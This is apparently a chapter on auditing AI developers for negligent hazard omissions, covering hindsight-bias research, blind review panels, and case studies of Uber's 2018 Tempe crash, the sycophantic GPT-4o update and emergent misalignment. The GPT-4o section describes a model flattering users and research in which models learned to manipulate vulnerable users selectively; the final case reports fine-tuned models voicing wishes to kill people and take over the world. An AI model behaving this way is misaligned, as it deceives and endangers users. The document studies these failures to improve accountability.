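Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, compared three ways of reducing hindsight bias. In their story, a strawberry farmer spends money on the workers' kitchens instead of flood barriers. In one version nothing happens, and in the other a flood kills a worker and two children. The researchers measured the outcome's effect as the difference between the average ratings for the two versions, divided by the typical spread of ratings within each version. An effect of 0 means the outcome made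 no difference.

| Safeguard | Effect on negligence ratings without it | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants estimate the chance of a flood before learning what happened | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Participants read both endings, then learn which one happened | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The reduction from estimating first was not statistically significant. Reading both endings worked much better for judgments of negligence, but the outcome still affected how much people blamed the farmer. Kneer and Skoczen report that the third safeguard, having an expert state how likely the flood had been beforehand, worked best. The participants were online volunteers judging a short invented story, so the exact figures may not apply to a panel of specialists reviewing a long file.

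Effort may explain why these results differ from those of the drawbridge trial. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people in earlier successful experiments had to state reasons why events might have gone differently, whereas their own students only had to think about it. Timing may matter too. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports promising results from an instruction that jurors receive before the case begins.

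### A panel that does not know what happened

Since warnings and first estimates give weak protection, the safest course is to withhold the outcome. A court can rarely do this, because jurors can infer from the lawsuit that an accident happened. But an auditor can give panel members a file that contains only what the developer could have obtained by 1 June, and ask them to apply the three tests.

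If the auditor asks the panel only whether the developer should have considered patients getting worse, the panel will guess that this omission led to an accident. The file should therefore list perhaps twelve variables, including several harmless omissions and a few variables that the developer did model. Before the panel meets, the auditor can show the file to 20 outsiders and ask which variable led to an accident. One or two should guess correctly by chance. If ten do, the wording reveals the answer, and someone who does not know the outcome should rewrite it.

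The panel should record its verdicts before anyone reveals the outcome, and those verdicts should stand. Kneer and Skoczen's participants gave sensible estimates at first and then changed their minds, so asking the panel to vote again would bring the bias back. If a member later notices that the panel misread a document and cites evidence from before the cut-off date, the auditor can allow a correction but should publish the original verdict beside it.

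Blind review is impossible when everyone has heard of the case, as Oeberst and Goeckenjan acknowledge about expert reports. The auditor must then use weaker measures. Panel members could write down how the deployment might have gone well, or failed in other ways, before discussing what happened. The auditor could also give them the hospital's figures from before June on how often waiting patients got worse, which would serve the same purpose as the expert's estimate in the flood experiment.

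*Hindsight Evidence* raises a more basic objection, that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was beforehand or how good the decision was. This is correct as a matter of probability. Suppose that before the launch, a 2% and a 40% chance of a death in the first year were equally plausible. If a patient does die in that year, the probability that the higher figure was right rises from 50% to about 95% (0.40 ÷ 0.42). An auditor should use that evidence to decide whether the missing variable affects the loss. It is much less useful for judging whether the developer was careless, because nobody had it on 1 June.

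A blind panel can also be too lenient. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate the chance of things that have not happened yet, which would mean that the committee's 24% was too low, not just that the trial's 58% was too high. The experiments show that withholding the outcome changes the verdict, but not that the new verdict is right. Withholding it still fits negligence law better, because negligence depends on what seemed reasonable beforehand.

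### When the panel shares the industry's blind spots

A panel of AI engineers may conclude that no reasonable developer would have thought of a variable because none of the panelists would have. Hiding the outcome from the panel makes this more likely, since professions often learn to look for a cause after it has led to an accident. Capture-recapture does not detect blind spots that the panelists share.

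As with the panels that list causes, a range of backgrounds matters more than the number of members. The 31 experts who approved UL 4600 included vehicle developers as well as people from an insurer, a consumer safety group, the US Department of Transportation and several universities. The auditor should ask members how the developer could have found the variable, not whether they would have thought of it themselves. If one nurse can explain what the developer would have learned in an hour, that should count for more than five engineers saying the variable never occurred to them.

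If the members still disagree, the auditor can report how each professional group voted. A split between clinicians and engineers is more informative than a majority verdict because it suggests that the developer consulted the wrong people.

### Five verdicts

Each variable on the reference list receives one of five verdicts. An entry stays "unknown" until the documents are available.

| Verdict | When it applies | Hospital example |
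|---|---|---|
| Included | The model can represent the variable, and the developer used it in a test, estimate or safeguard | Missing pages in a patient's record |
| Excluded with an adequate reason | The developer considered it and recorded a reason that was sound on the evidence of the time | Resent laboratory batches, after a test in April in which the software discarded every duplicate |
| Excluded without an adequate reason | The developer considered it but recorded no reason, or a poor one | Departments grade urgency differently |
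| Not considered but discoverable | Nothing shows that the developer thought of it, though an ordinary method or source would have revealed it | A patient gets worse after approval |
| Not discoverable then | The auditor and panel found no realistic route to it before the cut-off date | The painkiller that masks a symptom |

An omission that receives the third or fourth verdict is unreasonable only if the variable also passes the consequence and cost tests. If it fails either test, the auditor records the gap and notes that filling it would have changed nothing or would have cost too much, so that readers don't mistake a harmless clerical lapse for a dangerous one.

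An adequate reason has to address the risk, not only who is responsible for it. The theatre developer left out the coordinators' workload on the grounds that staffing is the hospital's business. That reason addresses only responsibility, so the verdict is "excluded without an adequate reason". A reason based on a test would be stronger, especially if the developer had also noted what new evidence would make it reconsider.

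Surgeons inflating urgency codes is a harder case, because the only pre-launch evidence of it is one surgeon's unpublished experience. If three of six fresh teams named it, the auditor could reasonably call it discoverable, while reporting that the other three did not name it. A verdict of "not discoverable then" is always provisional, because someone may later produce an old incident report that the panel didn't know about.

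### When a hazard list becomes evidence against its author

Developers have a practical reason to dislike this procedure. If a register lists worsening patients and explains why the developer built no alert for them, a patient's family who sues will use it as evidence. A lawyer might well advise the developer to write down less.

The drawbridge experiment gives this worry some support. Students in both the committee and trial versions were told about an official memorandum that listed flooding among the bridge's hazards and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. Three quarters of those in the committee version still thought that doing without an operator was reasonable, while most of those in the trial versions held the city liable. So a written warning does not by itself make a decision look negligent, but it offers little protection once the harm has happened. Kamin and Rachlinski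 did not test a version without the memorandum, so their results don't show whether the city would have done better by never writing it.

An audit gives developers an incentive to record their reasoning. Only a developer that did so can receive the finding "excluded with an adequate reason". A developer that kept no record will usually receive "not considered but discoverable" for the same variable, because a nurse, for example, could have explained the danger whether or not anyone took notes. Keeping no record helps only when a variable was hard to discover, and even then a record of a serious search would help more.

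An auditor can't control what a court does with the same register. Rane suggests that regulators could reward developers that are unusually open about dangerous behaviour and, in exceptional or low-risk cases, protect them from some liability through a safe harbour. That protection would have to depend on the quality of the record, or developers would claim it for padded lists. Until such a rule exists, a blind panel's verdict is some help to a careful developer. If the panel found the developer's written reason adequate without knowing about the death, the developer can present that finding to a jury that does know.

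## Three omissions tested against the standard

The theatre-list system is invented, so its evidence is tidier than real evidence, as three well-documented cases show: a fatal crash in 2018, a 2025 chatbot update that its maker withdrew within days, and a 2025 research finding that experts had failed to predict. Almost anyone who judges these cases already knows how they turned out, so the verdicts may be too harsh.

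### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

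The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software interpreted its sensor data. The software first registered the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Hard braking would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
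|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

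The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along it. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions, so it kept treating the woman as if she had just appeared. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

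At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. By the end of the delay, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and the design did not permit hard braking only to make a crash less severe, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

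The full omission is an interaction, in which somebody crosses away from a crosswalk while the software keeps reclassifying them. An auditor who listed only "a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk" would miss the reclassification. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so adding a jaywalking goal for pedestrians would not have helped her by itself.

The one-second delay belongs in a different part of the audit because the criticism of it concerns a safeguard, not a cause that Uber overlooked. Uber had considered late emergencies and chosen a response to them, citing false alarms as its reason. The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be reasonable in a prototype, but concludes that not braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous.

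### What Uber knew about jaywalkers

Uber made a new decision each time it sent a car out, so the cut-off date is the day of the crash. By then it had been training operators to deal with jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators they met jaywalkers on the road while the software was driving. The NTSB report says "routinely" in one chapter and "occasionally" in another, but either frequency would be enough. Beside the crash site, the median had a brick path across it and four signs telling people not to cross there.

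Uber's accident record was less informative, because none of the 37 crashes and incidents its test cars had been in while driving themselves since September 2016 involved a car hitting a pedestrian. The variable still passes the discoverability test, because any operator could have described jaywalkers in a few minutes. An engineer could have found the other half of the interaction by asking what happens to an object's history when its classification changes.

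This omission also passes the consequence test, although the most striking evidence doesn't isolate the effect of one variable. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. But Uber had changed several features by then, and its engineers knew which crash they were simulating.

Better evidence comes from the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber disabled during self-driving because its radar might interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Britain's Thatcham Research repeated the scenario with a dummy on a closed course and found that the car either avoided it or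 slowed significantly. A developer that had taken jaywalkers seriously would have had good reason to keep or replace this protection.

The result of the cost test depends on the safeguard. Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017, then switched to one, partly to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. Suppose a second person costs $30 an hour, a death counts as a loss of $10 million, and the car averages 20 mph. The second person is worth paying for if they prevent at least one death in about 6.7 million miles. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles, which is far too little to show that the cars were safe enough without a second person.

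The cameras Uber already had pointing at its operators were a cheaper safeguard, but it rarely checked the recordings. The few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Regularly checking a sample would have cost very little.

Jaywalking was therefore "excluded without an adequate reason". Uber knew about it and prepared its staff for it, but the NTSB report gives no reason for leaving it out of the software. The reclassification problem was probably "not considered but discoverable". Both omissions were unreasonable. At the time, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan, so it is unclear where anyone would have recorded a reason.

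Uber's defenders can argue that the company did include jaywalkers and relied on a trained human operator as its safeguard. If the software consistently classified someone as a pedestrian, it could predict from their movement that they would cross outside a crosswalk. The car was a prototype that everyone expected to make mistakes. The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and calculates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

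This is a serious argument, and it shows that Uber had thought of jaywalkers. But the safeguard worked only if operators paid attention, and Uber had already caught 18 of them on their phones. The NTSB lists poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so the conclusion that Uber acted unreasonably is a judgment based on the NTSB's evidence, not an NTSB finding.

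### The GPT-4o update that agreed too readily

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Only the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mentions doubts before the launch, and it also describes the tests and the launch decision. An auditor who read only the first would have missed the most useful evidence.

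During training, GPT-4o wrote answers, several reward signals scored them, and the training process made high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

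Invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings score them 4 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6. Neither signal has changed, so a team examining each one separately could easily miss the problem. The missing variable is how sycophantic the model becomes when all the changes are combined.

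Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. It ran safety tests, mostly for harm a malicious user might do, and its own experts spent time talking to the model. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but the other results were good, and OpenAI released it.

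The A/B test was less independent than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training makes the model more flattering, and the extra thumbs-ups then count as a success in the test.

Researchers had warned about this kind of reward five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users would barely reveal such behaviour. The experiment was a clear reason to check what the new reward had taught GPT-4o,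 even though its users were simulated and the behaviour it produced was more extreme than flattery.

OpenAI also had its own evidence. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Sycophancy easily passes the discoverability test, though an auditor would want to know when the discussions took place.

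The consequence test needs more thought, because a poor sycophancy score might not have stopped the launch. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block releases. However, it withdrew the update within days of seeing how the model behaved, even though this did some damage to its reputation. Clear evidence beforehand would therefore probably have led it to delay the update or give users' ratings less weight.

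OpenAI already had people working on related problems, so a basic test would probably have taken them days or weeks. If the update had led even one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users to make a seriously harmful decision, that would have been 500 people. The real rate is unknown, but the effort of testing seems small compared with the potential harm at almost any plausible rate.

The verdict is again "excluded without an adequate reason", and the omission was unreasonable. OpenAI knew of the risk but left it out of its launch tests because the research had not yet become part of the deployment process. That reason does not show that the risk was small.

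A defender of OpenAI could fairly reply that the testers' phrase "slightly off" is too vague to count as a warning. Companies release products every day despite somebody's unease, and the users who tried this model liked it. OpenAI adds that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, so the danger had grown while the company's attention was elsewhere. An auditor should give the testers' remarks little weight, but the verdict doesn't depend on them, because the company's discussions, its written rules and the published experiment all described the problem or its cause more precisely.

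Both accounts also come from OpenAI, which wrote them while apologising to its customers. A company in that position may exaggerate how clear the signs were to sound contrite, or leave out the most damaging ones. Checking for either would require OpenAI's internal records.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases over behavioural problems, even if the evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned an optional trial phase for volunteers and fuller notes on known limitations. These are sensible responses to the omission. Neither account gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version or its replacement, so there is no baseline for judging whether newer models are less sycophantic.

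### Insecure code and unrelated misbehaviour

The third case is an experiment rather than an accident. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that had security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world (Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

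Suppose a company fine-tunes a large model on its own archive of code, some of it insecure, and sells the result as a coding assistant. Its hazard model covers insecure code in the assistant's answers but omits the effect of the flawed training code on everything else the assistant says. The verdict depends on whether the company released the product in January 2025, before researchers found this effect, or in January 2026.

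*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result. Because the researchers fixed their plan before collecting answers, the survey is much better evidence of what experts expected than later memories of being surprised. The company's task would have been harder than the experts', because it would have had to think of the experiment rather than answer questions about it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, say that even Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found it by accident.

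Wang and colleagues suggest that the result was so unexpected because people would describe the training task as producing insecure code and the result as being generally evil, and nothing in the first description points to the second. The verdict for the January 2025 release is therefore "not discoverable then", and the company was not at fault for leaving the variable out.

One objection is that an effect discovered by accident can't have been very difficult to find. The company could have found it by asking its new model some ordinary questions, without having predicted it. It had reason to ask, because *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had shown that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the original model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on 48 questions the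 experimenters had chosen in advance, and 20% of the time on eight they picked afterwards because the results were interesting. At a 6% rate, a company that checked ten answers to such questions would miss the problem about 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰), but one that checked 50 would miss it less than 5% of the time.

This objection succeeds against a company that never checked how its fine-tuned model behaved. It is less convincing against one that followed the 2023 research, which measured whether models obeyed harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats a weaker tendency to refuse such requests as a separate failure from emergent misalignment. A company could therefore have run the test that the 2023 research suggested, found nothing wrong, and still sold a model that volunteered malicious ideas.

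In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and also found it after training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. They also found the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only scores for its answers. By January 2026, a company that sold fine-tuned models could hardly have missed all this, so the variable passes the discoverability test for that date. When it began to pass is debatable. A week after publication would be too soon to expect most companies to know about the effect, but six months seems ample for one whose main business is fine-tuning.

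Finding and fixing the problem would also have taken little effort. A few dozen open-ended questions would have been a reasonable check, and Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless training examples removed the misbehaviour caused by insecure code. If the company had tested its assistant and found malicious answers, it would surely have repaired the model or delayed the release, which satisfies the consequence test. The verdict for January 2026 is "not considered but discoverable", and the omission was unreasonable.

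Later research is the company's best defence. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven training runs that showed it, stopping early would have avoided the effect and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that minor properties of the training data could change the result. Even the quick repair was partly an artefact of answer length, and after the researchers corrected for length, the models could become misaligned again.

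These results came out between May and July 2026. An auditor can use them to decide whether the variable affected this assistant. If the company used a small model, the variable may not have had an effect, and the auditor would then remove it from the list of omissions. But the company can't cite these results as its reason for not checking in January, when the published evidence suggested the opposite.

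The effect has since become easier to anticipate, because a developer can now estimate before training which prompts are most likely to draw malicious answers. Li and colleagues used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar a prompt was to the training data. The more similar the prompt, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance from the training data and malice was −0.73. This figure is somewhat inflated because they reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Why such narrow training has such broad effects was still an open question in November 2026, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

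### Which search would have found each variable

The matches in this table are judgments made after the event, and nobody ran these searches before the cut-off dates.

| Missing variable | Most promising search | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody crosses away from a crosswalk while the software reclassifies them | Interviews with operators, then STPA on how the software tracks objects | Operators may have regarded jaywalkers as their own job |
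| The combined changes make GPT-4o sycophantic | A literature search, or STPA that includes training and testing | Users' approval looked like independent evidence |
| Insecure training code causes misbehaviour elsewhere | Open-ended questions to every fine-tuned model | The team might have tested only for refusals |

STPA would probably have helped most with the part of the Tempe car's failure that operators could not see. The software was a controller with an inaccurate model of the road, and analysts who asked how that model could become wrong would have had a good chance of finding the discarded history. A HAZOP team might have taken "pedestrians cross at crosswalks" as the intent and applied the guide word "other than", which would have identified jaywalking immediately but not the reclassification.

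In OpenAI's case, the analysts might have needed a diagram that included ChatGPT and its users, along with the people who chose the rewards and the people who approved the launch. They could then have seen that users' ratings reached both of these last two groups, so misleading ratings could distort the training and the check on it.

Guide words might have produced the right phrase for the insecure code. Applying "as well as" to what the model learns from its training data gives "the model learns something else as well as how to write code". But in January 2025 a sensible team would probably have written "no credible cause" and moved on. Given the survey, expert panels would probably have done no better. This is the only one of the three variables that seems to have needed an experiment.

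### How the date and the wording change the verdict

The date hardly matters to whether Uber could have discovered its omission, since people crossed roads in the wrong place long before 2018. It matters more to how dangerous the omission was. If the same car, with the same gap in its software, had driven the same route in August 2017, a second employee would have been sitting beside the operator and might have looked up or told her to put the phone away.

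The case against OpenAI would have been weaker a year earlier, in April 2024, when Williams and Carroll had not yet published their experiment and fewer people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice. The verdict would then have depended largely on when the company's internal discussions began. In the insecure code case, a difference of only a few months reversed the verdict.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends just as much on how precisely it is described. "The software misjudges a road user", "the update has a bad effect on some users" and "fine-tuning makes the model less safe" were all foreseeable on every date considered here. Nobody could have foreseen a harm described in as much detail as the software classifying one woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within five seconds. Describing each harm only as precisely as the safeguard requires settles the first two cases.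 Uber needed to know that people jaywalk and that its software discarded their history when it reclassified them, and OpenAI needed to know that users reward agreement.

For the insecure code, the answer depends on which safeguard the auditor is considering. The company would have needed to know about the specific effect to remove flawed code from the training data for the sake of the assistant's general behaviour, and it could not have known about that effect in January 2025. But a suspicion that fine-tuning might change more than intended was enough reason to ask the finished assistant a few dozen ordinary questions. An auditor could reasonably excuse the company for not cleaning the data and still criticise it if it only asked the assistant about code.
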